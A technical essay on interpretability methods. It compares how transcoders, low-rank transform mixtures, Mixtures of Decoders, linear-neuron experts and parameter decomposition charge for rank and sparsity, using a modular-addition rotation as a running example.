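*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes an inherent difficulty of transcoders. A ReLU MLP is linear wherever the same neurons stay active, but the matrices it applies have relatively high rank. A sparse transcoder can replace them only with low-rank matrices.

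The natural way to compare a transcoder with the MLP it replaces is through their Jacobians, the matrices that record how each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, which is 1 for a perfect match up to scale. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, it was about 0.3. Latents whose encoder and decoder both resemble those of a single neuron in the original MLP reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the others together reached about 0.05. The other latents help to predict the layer's output, but their rank-one maps have little in common with the way the layer computes it.

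### Rotations and lookup tables

Suppose a model represents the last digit of a number as a position on each of two circles, the first with ten positions and the second with five. Together, the circles span a four-dimensional subspace. To add 3, a layer can rotate the first circle by three tenths of a full turn and the second by three fifths, and output the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives addition in modular arithmetic as a case where a rotation describes the algorithm more directly than a collection of features does.

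The matrix for this rotation has rank four. A transcoder can implement it by reading four perpendicular coordinates and writing each one along its rotated axis. Because the ReLU removes negative values, each coordinate needs two latents, one for each sign. That makes eight latents, of which four are active unless some coordinate is zero. Each encoder must also respond to the instruction to add 3, since the vector that reads the coordinate also determines whether the latent is active.

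A lookup table has a lower L0. Ten latents can each respond to one of the ten digits and write the answer, so that one latent is active instead of four. Handling every addend from 0 to 9 this way takes 100 latents, one for each pair of digits. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary 2025 update from Anthropic by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, reports latents of this kind, including one for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)". It describes transcoders as shattering a computation into very small pieces. The lookup table gives the right answers, but no latent in it rotates anything, and it is practical only because there are few digits. If the input could point anywhere in the four dimensions, the covering bound for a single active direction would require a thousand times as many latents for each tenfold reduction in error.

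Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, produced the same effect deliberately. His target function takes the absolute value of every input entry. Two ReLU latents per entry can compute this exactly, and transcoders normally learned this solution. He then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with ones in the first three entries and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that activated on this input and produced the whole output, so that one latent was active instead of three. The true Jacobian at that input is diagonal, since each output depends only on its own entry, but the extra latent made all three outputs depend on all three entries. Adding a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the true one removed the extra latent.

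A penalty on each latent doesn't always produce a lookup table. Feucht and colleagues traced base-10 addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP, which write into a low-dimensional subspace. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found that three public transcoders contain latents that copy these neurons. Removing those latents' contributions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Like a transcoder latent, an MLP neuron reads one direction and writes another, so the model itself builds the operation from rank-one pieces. The transcoders recover many of these pieces but don't show that they belong to one operation.

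### A linear path outside the count

A skip transcoder adds a matrix that is active on every input:

$$\hat y = W_{dec}\,f(x)+b_{dec}+W_{skip}\,x$$

For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained skip transcoders on every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their sparsity penalty counts the nonzero entries of $f(x)$ and leaves out $W_{skip}$. They intend the skip path to handle "rotations or other affine mappings", so that the latents can be used for what is new or nonlinear.

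Leaving the skip matrix out of the count is correct for index bits, because identifying a component that is always active takes no bits. The matrix also adds little storage. For GPT-2, it adds 589,824 numbers to the 37.7 million in a transcoder with 24,576 latents. But it can act on all 768 dimensions at once, and an average L0 of 20 doesn't measure how much of the layer's computation it performs.

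The skip path, which L0 does not count, also changes what the latents mean. Suppose the four-dimensional subspace is in use on every input, but the layer rotates it on only a fraction $f$ of them. If latents perform the rotation, they add an average of $4f$ to L0. If the skip path performs it, latents have to cancel it on the other inputs, which adds an average of $4(1-f)$. The skip path gives the lower L0 when $f > 1/2$. At $f = 0.9$, the average falls from 3.6 to 0.4, and the latents are active on the inputs where the layer does not rotate the subspace.

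### Gating whole low-rank matrices

Lindsey and colleagues replace the MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT:

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

The vector $e_t$ and the threshold $b_t$ determine when and how strongly transform $t$ is active, and the low-rank matrix $U_tV_t$ determines what the transform does. In the rotation example, $e_t$ detects the instruction to add 3, the four rows of $V_t$ read the coordinates, and the four columns of $U_t$ write the rotated coordinates. The same transform also handles negative coordinates, because the nonlinear function $\phi$ applies only to the gate.

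Training minimises the error in predicting the MLP's output plus a sparsity penalty on

$$\lVert U_tV_t\rVert_F\;\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The penalty can be the sum of these products, as in L1, or the sum of their hyperbolic tangents, which level off at 1. With a gate value of 1, different transforms compare as follows:

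| Transform | Rank | L1 | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one direction | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Rotates four dimensions | 4 | 2 | 0.96 |
| The same rotation as four separate transforms | 1 each | 4 | 3.05 |
| Rotates 512 dimensions | 512 | 22.6 | 1.00 |
| Rotates 512 dimensions and shrinks them a hundredfold | 512 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The penalty has no separate term for rank. Its L1 version grows with the square root of the rank if all singular values are equal, like the weighted group lasso, but stays small for a weak transform of any rank. The tanh version penalizes a strong transform almost equally whether it acts on four dimensions or 512.

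The L1 penalty can favor merging transforms that do separate jobs. Take two rank-one transforms of norm 1 that read from perpendicular directions and write to perpendicular directions. As separate transforms, they incur a penalty of 2 when an input needs both and 1 when it needs only one. The merged transform incurs a penalty of $\sqrt2$ in either case. If the two are needed equally often and the unneeded half does no harm, merging lowers the average penalty when more than 59% of the inputs that need one also need the other. An L0 penalty favors merging if the two are ever needed together, as it does for blocks.

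The researchers set upper limits on the ranks in advance. The best allocation they found had $N$ transforms of rank 512, $2N$ of rank 256, and so on down to $16N$ of rank 32, so each of the five sizes had the same total rank. It did better than giving every transform the same rank with the same total number of parameters. A transform of rank $r$ has as many parameters as $r$ transcoder latents, plus a gate vector, so a transcoder with as many parameters as this allocation has about 83 times as many units.

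Lindsey and colleagues compared transcoders and mixtures of low-rank maps on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with matched parameters and L0 as the measure of complexity. At the same L0, the mixtures had much lower reconstruction error. The smallest mixtures did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, the largest of which had about 10 million latents. In an 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians matched the MLP's more closely than the transcoders' did at the same L0, and the match held up better as the replacement layers grew.

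Matching the parameter counts keeps storage equal, so the mixtures' advantage didn't come from extra weights. But their L0 counts a rank-512 transform as one unit. Ten active transforms have a combined rank of 320 to 5,120, limited by the dimension of the activation space, while ten active latents have a combined rank of at most ten. Lindsey and colleagues found that higher-rank transforms tend to activate more often. Counting gates is fair only if the reader already has the layer's input and can compute the coordinates inside each transform.

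The Jacobian result also needs careful interpretation. Olah argues that a replacement layer shouldn't match the MLP's Jacobian perfectly. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features, activating it should produce one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones from the others. High-rank transforms can copy the small ones too, which improves the match without describing anything the layer uses on that input.

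A transform's activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder latent's. One high-rank transform is active on full stops and another on Spanish text. It is harder to work out what the transforms do. Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly, but they could make little sense of the pairs. They had more success when they traced particular outputs and recorded which transforms carried the influence of one feature to another. Some of these transforms performed recognisable operations, while others seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

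### Full-rank experts from shared weights

A Mixture of Decoders gates matrices of full rank, which Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, call experts. The layer first computes hidden units $z$ with an encoder of the same form and width as the original MLP's. A separate gating matrix selects $K$ experts and gives each a coefficient $a_n$. The output is

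$$\mathrm{MxD}(x)=\sum_n a_n W_n^\top z$$

In GPT-2, the layer has 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs, so each $W_n$ has 2.36 million entries. With the 21,490 experts that Oldfield and colleagues used, independent matrices would take 50.7 billion numbers. They therefore build every expert from one shared decoder $D$ and a list of 768 scale factors $c_n$:

$$W_n=D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$$

An expert computes the shared output $D^\top z$ and multiplies each entry by its own scale factor. If the first three entries of the shared output are $(2,-1,4)$ and the factors are $(1,3,0.5)$, the expert's output begins $(2,-3,2)$. If no factor is zero, the scaling is reversible, so $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$. Oldfield and colleagues computed the ranks of 2,000 trained experts in each of four models and found that the average rank in each model was 99% of the maximum.

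Each additional expert takes 768 numbers for the scale factors and 768 for the gate. The total of 1,536 is the same as for one transcoder latent in GPT-2, although the latent has rank one and the expert has rank 768. The expert's description is short because the reader already has $D$. Its rank is therefore a poor measure of its own complexity. A matrix of rank $r$ takes $r(m+n-r)$ numbers to describe to a reader who starts from nothing, and using that count for the expert would overstate its storage more than a thousandfold.

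The factorisation also limits what the experts can do together. Adding them up gives

$$\sum_n a_nW_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}\Big(\sum_n a_nc_n\Big)$$

so any set of active experts amounts to one rescaling of the shared decoder. In the rotation example, the hidden units and $D$ must already produce the rotated coordinates before an expert can strengthen or weaken them. An expert can switch the rotated subspace on without affecting anything else only if the subspace lines up with the 768 output axes. Otherwise the hidden units have to do the switching, and $K$ doesn't count them.

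Oldfield and colleagues trained Mixtures of Decoders, ordinary transcoders and skip transcoders on GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama-3.2-3B, with 480 million tokens each. They compared how well each model predicted text after one of these layers replaced the MLP. With equal numbers of active units, the Mixtures of Decoders did better than both kinds of transcoder at every level of sparsity. The ordinary transcoders had the same number of parameters as the Mixtures of Decoders, and the skip transcoders had slightly more. At the smallest $K$, the Mixtures of Decoders had reconstruction errors up to ten times smaller. Single experts were about as good as transcoder latents at detecting concepts such as news topics, though slightly worse on average at ten tasks that required information about a particular token.

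Much of the accuracy seems to come from the part outside the count. The models' predictions were almost equally good at every value of $K$, which would be surprising if the selected experts accounted for most of the accuracy. One expert usually became active on all inputs and performed a common transformation, which Oldfield and colleagues compare to a skip path. The hidden units also affect accuracy. In Llama-3.2-3B, giving them the original MLP's gated form made the error almost ten times smaller than using a plain ReLU or GELU layer.

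Full rank only partly explains the advantage over transcoders. Oldfield and colleagues also tested experts with restricted ranks, keeping 32 active and the number of parameters fixed. Predictions became clearly worse as the rank fell but remained far better than those of transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms perform narrower functions that are easier to interpret, but they haven't tested this against a Mixture of Decoders.

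### Experts with a single linear neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, goes to the other extreme and shrinks each expert to a single neuron. The layer replaces the MLP while the language model itself is in training, so researchers can study it directly without fitting a substitute afterwards. For an input $z$, it computes

$$\sum_{i:\,g_i\neq0} g_i\,w^{out}_i\,w^{in\top}_i z$$

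In each channel, a gating network selects eight neurons from a large pool and supplies their weights $g_i$. The layer sums several channels, each with its own neurons. With the gating weights fixed, each channel applies a matrix of rank at most eight. A rotation in four dimensions takes four neurons, half as many as in a transcoder, because a linear neuron can take negative values and the gating network handles the instruction to add 3.

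Schug applies no nonlinear function to the neurons, and adding one made the model worse. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 18.2 without a nonlinear function and between 20.6 and 21.1 with each of three common ones. Selecting the neurons evidently supplies enough nonlinearity. Given the same amount of computation, the new layer was competitive with dense MLPs and with mixtures of larger experts.

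Although his units were small, Schug interpreted the low-rank map that the selected neurons form together, rather than each neuron separately. He treated the combined map at each token as one circuit, identified by its gating weights, and searched for tokens with similar circuits. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, the circuit for "dog" had other animals among its nearest neighbours, and circuits for names resembled one another. Replacing a noun's circuits with those of a different noun moved the model's choice of adjective part of the way towards the one that fits the other noun.

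### The rotation under each charge

The table counts the single operation of adding 3 in a 768-dimensional activation space, leaving out biases and thresholds.

| Form | Units stored | Units active | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents that read coordinates | 8 | 4 | 12,288 |
| Transcoder latents as a lookup table | 10 | 1 | 15,360 |
| Linear neurons | 4 | 4 | 6,144, plus a gating network |
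| A transform of rank four | 1 | 1 | 6,912 |
| A full-rank expert with its own matrix | 1 | 1 | 590,592 |
| A Mixture of Decoders expert | 1 | 1 | 1,536, plus the shared matrices |

The lookup table and the rank-four transform both have an L0 of 1, but they differ in how many parameters they store. For all ten addends, the lookup table needs 100 latents and 153,600 parameters, while ten transforms need 69,120 parameters. With 100 possible values instead of ten digits, and still four dimensions, the table would need 10,000 latents, compared with 100 transforms. A comparison at equal L0 therefore favours transforms only if it also limits the number of parameters, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

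Counting complexity per latent has another drawback for rotations. All four singular values of a rotation are equal, so any four perpendicular axes split it into rank-one maps equally well. The eight latents that read coordinates must use one of these sets of axes, so a researcher who interprets them one by one is studying an arbitrary choice of axes.

The full-rank expert has the opposite problem. Its matrix also acts on the other 764 dimensions, and counting complexity per gate gives the same total whether those dimensions hold faint leftovers or several unrelated operations. Even the rank-four transform needs further analysis, because someone has to examine its entries to see that it is a rotation.

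In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for a penalty that avoids both problems in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In each head, the matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. Their penalty multiplies the nuclear norms of the two matrices and raises the product to a power $\beta$ between one half and 1. For two independent rules with rank-one matrices of norm 1, the total penalty is 2 in separate heads and $4^\beta$ in a shared head, which is larger if $\beta$ is above one half. For a single behaviour that matches tokens along $N$ directions and copies along $M$, the penalty is about $(NM)^\beta$ in one head. Splitting that behaviour into rank-one heads would require one for each pairing of a matching direction with a copying direction, for a total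 penalty of $NM$, which is larger if $\beta$ is below 1.

In training, some of the resulting heads implemented single rules and others copied longer patterns, but the results were messy and the team moved on to simpler experiments. In one, they grouped one-dimensional attention features that move information between the same places, to see how many dimensions each behaviour copies. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, although the team had expected many small groups and a few large ones. There was no gap between narrow and broad behaviours that could serve as a natural limit on rank.

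## An index charge plus a rank charge in parameter decomposition

The low-rank mixtures required the rank of every transform to be fixed before training. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, lets a component have any rank and span any number of weight matrices, but larger components add more to the total complexity. Each component's contribution has one part for specifying its index and another that grows with its rank.

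### Deriving the charge

Braun and colleagues start with the case in which every component is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. For each input, the method calculates an attribution for every component, a number that estimates how much the component affected the network's output. Suppose a sender transmits these attributions at $\alpha$ bits each. When most of them are zero, sending only the nonzero ones takes fewer bits, as with an SAE's coefficients, even though each then needs another $\log_2 C$ bits to identify which of the $C$ components it belongs to. With 1,000 components, five of them active, and 16 bits per attribution, this takes $5\times(10+16)=130$ bits, while the full list takes 16,000.

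Two rank-one pieces that are always active together, such as the two halves of the weekday rotation, take $2\log_2 C+2\alpha$ bits as separate components. As one rank-two component, they need only one index and take $\log_2 C+2\alpha$ bits. Merging them therefore saves $\log_2 C$ bits on every input that uses them. The $2\alpha$ stays the same because Braun and colleagues count one attribution for each rank-one piece, even inside a larger component.

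The same reasoning applies to any number of pieces, in any number of matrices. The total for an input $x$ is

$$L(x)=\sum_{c\text{ active on }x}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$. A component with rank two in one matrix and rank one in another adds $\log_2 C+3\alpha$. The $\log_2 C$ is an index cost with names of fixed length, and the rank term is a coordinate cost at $\alpha$ bits per coordinate.

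When an input needs only one of two merged pieces, the merged component also adds $\alpha$ bits for the other. The size of $\alpha$ therefore determines how closely the activity of two pieces must coincide before merging them saves bits. If $\alpha$ is zero, rank adds nothing, every merger helps, and the best decomposition is the original network as a single component. As $\alpha$ grows, fewer mergers save bits, although two pieces that no input needs separately should merge at any finite $\alpha$. Braun and colleagues describe the limit of infinite $\alpha$ as a decomposition into rank-one components only.

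### What counts as active

The formula charges only for active components, so a decomposition could get a low complexity by labeling too few components as active. Suppose a layer copies a plane unchanged, and the activations in the plane point to the five corners of a regular pentagon. Five rank-one maps could each copy one corner, so that every input needs one rank-one map instead of one rank-two map. These five maps add up to 2.5 times the layer's matrix. We can correct the sum by adding a sixth component equal to $-1.5$ times the matrix and declaring it inactive on every input.

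Braun and colleagues describe a general version of this trick, in which the components are unrelated to how the network really works and a last component makes up the difference. To rule it out, they require the output to stay the same when we remove any amount of each inactive component, in any combination. The pentagon decomposition fails this test because removing the four unneeded copying maps while keeping the sixth component makes the output $1-1.5=-0.5$ times what it should be.

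Checking every combination of components is infeasible, so the method estimates the effect of removing each one. For each output, it multiplies the gradient with respect to the weights by the component's weights, which gives a first-order estimate. The component's attribution is the root mean square of these estimates over all outputs. The method then runs the network again with only the most strongly attributed components. The researcher must choose in advance the average number of components, $k$, to use per input in a batch.

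Training minimises three quantities: the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components, the output error of the second run, and a penalty that stands in for the rank of the active components.

### Replacing rank with singular values

Rank, like L0, changes only in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Braun and colleagues replace the rank of each matrix with

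$$\sum_m \sigma_m^p$$

where the $\sigma_m$ are the matrix's singular values and $p$ is at most 1. This is the Schatten-$p$ norm raised to the power $p$. At $p=1$ it is the nuclear norm, which Dalili and Mahdavi also use. As $p$ approaches zero, every nonzero term approaches 1 and the sum approaches the rank.

The method stores each matrix as a sum of outer products $u_mv_m^\top$ and uses the product of the lengths of $u_m$ and $v_m$ in place of $\sigma_m$, to avoid a singular value decomposition at every training step. Minimising the penalty pushes these vectors towards the true singular vectors.

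The experiments used $p=1$ or $p=0.9$, which is a long way from counting ranks:

| Singular values | Rank | $p=1$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.32 |
| ten values of 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.24 |

At $p=0.9$, doubling the size of a rank-one matrix raises the penalty almost as much as adding a second direction, and a weak matrix of rank ten has a lower penalty than a rank-one matrix of normal size. The penalty also does little to discourage splitting a matrix across components. If two active components each contain half of the same rank-one matrix, their summed rank is 2 instead of 1, but the penalty rises by only 7% at $p=0.9$ and not at all at $p=1$.

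A network's weights can also change size without changing what the network computes. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, doubling the matrix before a ReLU and halving the one after it gives the same outputs. For a component with a rank-one part of size 1 in each matrix, this rescaling raises the penalty at $p=0.9$ from 2 to 2.40, while the summed rank remains 2. The penalty on a mechanism therefore depends partly on how training happened to distribute the scale between layers.

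A forum post, *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps*, describes this dependence on scale as a fault. It tests the method on an identity matrix with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and the method seemed to work better in some circumstances with a penalty that ignored scale. For $p$ below 1, the slope of $\sigma^p$ also grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, which causes a numerical problem, so the post recommends adding a small constant before taking the power.

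### Rank in the toy models

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose correct components they thought they knew. The simplest was a toy model of superposition, which compresses five input features into two dimensions with a matrix $W$ and expands them again with $W^\top$ and a ReLU. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs. The expected components are the five columns of $W$, each treated as a rank-one matrix that maps one feature to its direction in the plane.

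A singular value decomposition can't find these components, because it splits a matrix of rank two into only two pieces. Most inputs would then need both pieces. For an input with one feature, splitting $W$ into its five columns takes $\log_2 5+\alpha$ bits and leaving it whole takes $2\alpha$ bits, so splitting gives the shorter description if $\alpha$ is above about 2.3.

The method found all five columns, and all 40 columns in a larger, ten-dimensional version. The average cosine similarity between the true columns and their best matches was at least 0.996. But the learned columns were only 89% of the correct length in the small model and 94% in the larger one. Braun and colleagues suspect this is because the rank penalty, which falls as singular values shrink, conflicts with the need to reproduce the output.

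The next network had to compute $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron contributed to several functions. The method again produced one component per function, and the components used largely the same neurons as the original network. To test whether the components were independent, the researchers removed half of them at random. The output error rose only slightly if they kept the components for the active inputs, but rose a lot if they removed those components too. Some components also computed part of a second function.

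Choosing $k$ was difficult. On average, one input feature was present at a time. With $k=1.28$, most batches had room for more components than features, and the method spread some functions over several components. With $k=1$, more components computed two functions in full, even though this raised their rank.

The third network computed the same functions with its 50 neurons split between two layers. The learned components spanned both layers, as intended, but more of them computed two functions than in the single-layer network, which the penalty was supposed to prevent. The problem disappeared when the researchers limited every component to rank one in each matrix, because a component needs rank two to compute two functions.

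The charge also favours components that stay within a layer, as the two-layer network shows. A function computed in one layer needs a rank-one part in the layer's input matrix and another in its output matrix, which adds $2\alpha$. If the same function uses neurons in two layers, it has four such parts and adds $4\alpha$. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this bias remains because rank has meaning only relative to particular matrices. They suggest that a variant of the learning coefficient from singular learning theory might measure simplicity without it.

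In all three networks, the researchers expected components of rank one in each matrix, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the charge can keep a unit of higher rank in one component. A network that they built by hand was a better test. It had four trigonometric functions, each switched on by its own control input and computed by ten neurons across two layers. The neurons for one function read only $x$ and the control input, so their part of an input matrix can have rank two. In the best of many runs, most weights ended up in the right component, but some of the weights that belonged to two components in one layer ended up in the others. Braun and colleagues suggest that the extra charge for using another layer may have caused this.

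### Fixing every piece at rank one

By June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues had replaced the method with stochastic parameter decomposition, partly to save memory. The new method builds everything from rank-one subcomponents and has no rank penalty. The four-layer language model of 2026 has about 28 million weights outside its embeddings, so storing 10,000 components of the network's full size would take 280 billion numbers. The 38,912 rank-one subcomponents that the later decomposition used take 121 million. Apollo Research developed the original method. When it announced that method on an online forum, it already planned to find rank-one pieces first and then group them to minimise the description length. It had also noticed that limiting the rank made training more stable.

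Another reason was that the rank penalty conflicted with the requirement that the components add up to the original weights. If the penalty shrinks a correct component, the sum comes out too small and other components have to make up the difference. Without the penalty, the learned columns in the two superposition models were 99% and 101% of the correct length.

Under this formula, when every piece has rank one, each active piece adds $\log_2 C+\alpha$ bits. For a given number of pieces, minimising the total therefore means minimising the number of active pieces, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The method can postpone the question of rank until the pieces are grouped, and only then does a researcher need to choose $\alpha$.

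The new method also replaced gradient attributions and the fixed number $k$ with the trained causal importance $g$. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between $g$ and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same. A penalty pushes $g$ down. This tests the strict definition of inactivity on random combinations, so the sixth component in the pentagon example would cause errors as soon as it was partly present.

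To test the method on a multidimensional mechanism, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the superposition models. In the smaller model, the matrix has rank two and copies the plane that contains the five features. The method used only two of the 20 available pieces for this matrix, and nearly every input needed both. In the larger model, it used ten pieces. The attribution-based method failed on these networks.

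The pentagon shows why extra pieces don't help. Five maps that each copy one corner's direction add up to the identity if each is scaled by 0.4, but then the map for an input's own corner supplies only 40% of the output and the other four supply the rest. All five would be active instead of two. A transcoder's latents don't have to add up to fixed weights, so it can assign one full-strength latent to each corner.

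Stochastic parameter decomposition also corrected an earlier result for the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. The attribution-based method had divided both the input and output matrices into 100 parts, one for each function. Stochastic parameter decomposition divided the input matrix the same way but found 50 pieces in the output matrix, many of which were active even when the input contained a single feature. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these pieces as one component of rank 50 and blame the earlier result on a poor choice of $k$. That choice allowed only 1.28 active components per input, so a component that was always active would have left almost no room for the others.

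The earlier answer would have the shorter description length under the formula alone. At $\alpha=16$, an always-active component of rank 50 adds about 807 bits to every input, while a rank-one component for a single function adds about 23. Only the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and tolerate removal in any combination can rule out the option with the shorter description. A description length in this form is useful for comparing valid decompositions, but not for checking whether a decomposition is valid.

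When the researchers spread the neurons over two or three layers, the input matrices again split into one group of pieces for each function, and the output matrices produced one large component spanning all the layers. The results varied with the random starting point. The researchers could see which pieces belonged together in these toy networks because they knew what each network computed, but grouping the pieces of a language model would require an automatic rule.

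### When merging two pieces saves bits

In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues supplied that rule by returning to the cost from 2025. They divide the rank-one pieces into $k$ groups and define a group as active if at least one of its members is, counting a member as active when its causal importance is above 0.01. If group $i$ is active $s_i$ times in the data and contains $r_i$ pieces, the total cost is

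$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha r_i)$$

To see when two rank-one pieces should merge, consider the inputs that use them. On an input that needs both, merging saves one name, or $\log_2 k$ bits. On an input that needs only one, merging adds $\alpha$ bits for the other. Merging therefore lowers the total if

$$(\text{inputs that need both})\times\log_2 k \;>\; (\text{inputs that need only one})\times\alpha$$

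Suppose each piece is active on $s$ inputs, and let $\mathrm{co}$ be the chance that one is needed given that the other is. Then $s\,\mathrm{co}$ inputs need both and $2s(1-\mathrm{co})$ need only one. Substituting these numbers gives the rule in the paper:

$$\alpha<\frac{\mathrm{co}}{1-\mathrm{co}}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

The merged group is active on every input that needs at least one of the two pieces, which is $s(2-\mathrm{co})$ inputs. The paper's general merge formula instead uses a symbol that the paper defines as the number of inputs on which both pieces are active. Taken literally, the formula would make every merger save bits. For example, two pieces that never occur together would form a group that is never active and so adds no bits. The paper's definition of an active group and its rule for $\alpha$ both require the count of inputs that need at least one of the pieces.

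With 10,000 groups, a name takes 13.3 bits, and the rule gives these thresholds:

| $\alpha$ in bits | Pieces merge if $\mathrm{co}$ is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 |
| 24,576 | 0.9997 |

Whether the weekday plane counts as one component or two would depend on $\alpha$. Suppose two rank-one pieces process the plane and all seven days are equally common. Each piece can be inactive on at most one day, so both are active on at least five. In the case least favourable to merging, merging saves 13.3 bits on each of five days and adds $\alpha$ bits on each of the other two. The pieces then form one component only if $\alpha$ is below 33 bits.

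Larger groups are harder to extend. If a single piece joins a group of rank ten, an input that requires only the single piece takes $10\alpha$ extra bits, while an input that requires only the group takes $\alpha$ extra. The calculation also uses the number of pieces as the group's rank, which can overstate the rank because two pieces in one matrix that write to the same direction sum to a rank-one matrix.

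The rule for $\alpha$ leaves out a small effect that the full cost includes. Each merger reduces the number of groups by one, which slightly shortens all the other names. At $k=10{,}000$, this saves 0.00014 bits per name, or about 0.03 bits per token when 205 pieces are active. Merging two unrelated pieces that never occur together adds $2f\alpha$ bits per token, where $f$ is the fraction of tokens on which each is active. At $\alpha=16$, the saving exceeds this addition, and merging lowers the full cost, if each piece is active on fewer than about one token in 1,100.

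This happens because all names have the same length, so a rare piece lengthens the other pieces' names as much as a common one does. If each name's length were fitted to how often its piece is used, merging two equally common pieces would save only one bit each time one of them is used, much less than the 16 bits the merge adds.

To find the groups, the algorithm starts with each piece in its own group and merges two groups at a time. Always choosing the best merger could lead to a poor grouping, so it chooses at random with a strong preference for the best ones. With the paper's settings, it picks one of the five best mergers about 63% of the time. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the stage at which further mergers began to raise the total charge.

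### What α measures

The thresholds for 16 and 24,576 bits correspond to two interpretations of $\alpha$. In 2025, Braun and colleagues defined it as the number of bits for one attribution, and 16 bits is a common precision for a single number. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used it for the number of bits needed to represent the weights themselves. A rank-one piece of a 768 by 768 matrix consists of two vectors with 1,536 numbers in total, which take 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. The formula looks the same, but its rank term now counts the bits for storing the weights instead of the bits for a coordinate, and it counts them again at every use.

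A commenter on Apollo Research's announcement objected to the earlier interpretation. They asked why a merged component of rank two should need $2\alpha$ bits, when the method calculates one attribution for the whole component and uses it to decide whether the component is active. One of the developers replied that the description was meant to encode the attribution of each rank-one piece separately. Calculating the total does involve adding up those attributions, but the developer agreed that the method doesn't require storing them.

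The developer also found this part of the argument unsatisfying. Bob could add up the attributions before sending them to Alice, because she needs only the total to know which components to run. The separate numbers matter only if Alice wants to do something else with them, perhaps study how the effects passed through the network without repeating Bob's calculations. The commenter objected that "Alice has no use for the rank-1 attributions" and remained unconvinced that the description should constrain the components.

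If the objection is right, an active component takes $\log_2 C+\alpha$ bits whatever its rank. Merging components could then never lengthen the description, and the whole network would again be the best component. The commenter kept a penalty on rank but justified it separately, as a preference for simple components. The objection holds for a reader who has both the input and the dictionary, but a reader without the input needs a separate number for each dimension.

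The 2026 paper avoids the problem by describing two readers. The first receives explanations for a whole dataset and gets the dictionary once at the start, so this reader needs only the names of the active components, which take $\log_2 k$ bits each. The second receives the explanation of a single input with no dictionary, so this reader needs the weights of every active component. The complexity measure combines what both readers need, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the second reader's part.

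Treating both readers equally would set $\alpha$ at 24,576 for the smaller matrices. With 205 rank-one pieces active per token, the names take about 2,700 bits and the weights about 5 million, so names would hardly affect the total and only pieces that are almost inseparable would merge. Setting $\alpha$ to 16 makes 1,536 bits of weights count as much as one bit of a name. The single $\alpha$ also does not account for matrix size. A rank-one piece of a 768 by 3,072 MLP matrix contains 3,840 numbers, 2.5 times as many as a piece of a 768 by 768 attention matrix, but adds the same amount to the total.

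$\alpha$ controls how finely the method divides the network. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend thinking about it through the merge rule, which lets a researcher decide how often two pieces should coincide before they count as one. They did not carefully test a range of values, and they warn that their groups may not be the best possible. They also rarely used grouping, because they could usually interpret the rank-one pieces individually. So there is little evidence from language models about whether these charges produce sensible larger units.

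### Pieces that work together but stay apart

The grouping method compares pieces only at the same token position, so it can miss pieces that work together across positions. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. One piece computes a key at the earlier position, and another computes a query at the current one. Even if the network always uses these pieces together, they may never be active at the same position. Their $\mathrm{co}$ is then zero, so the rule for $\alpha$ keeps them separate at any positive $\alpha$.

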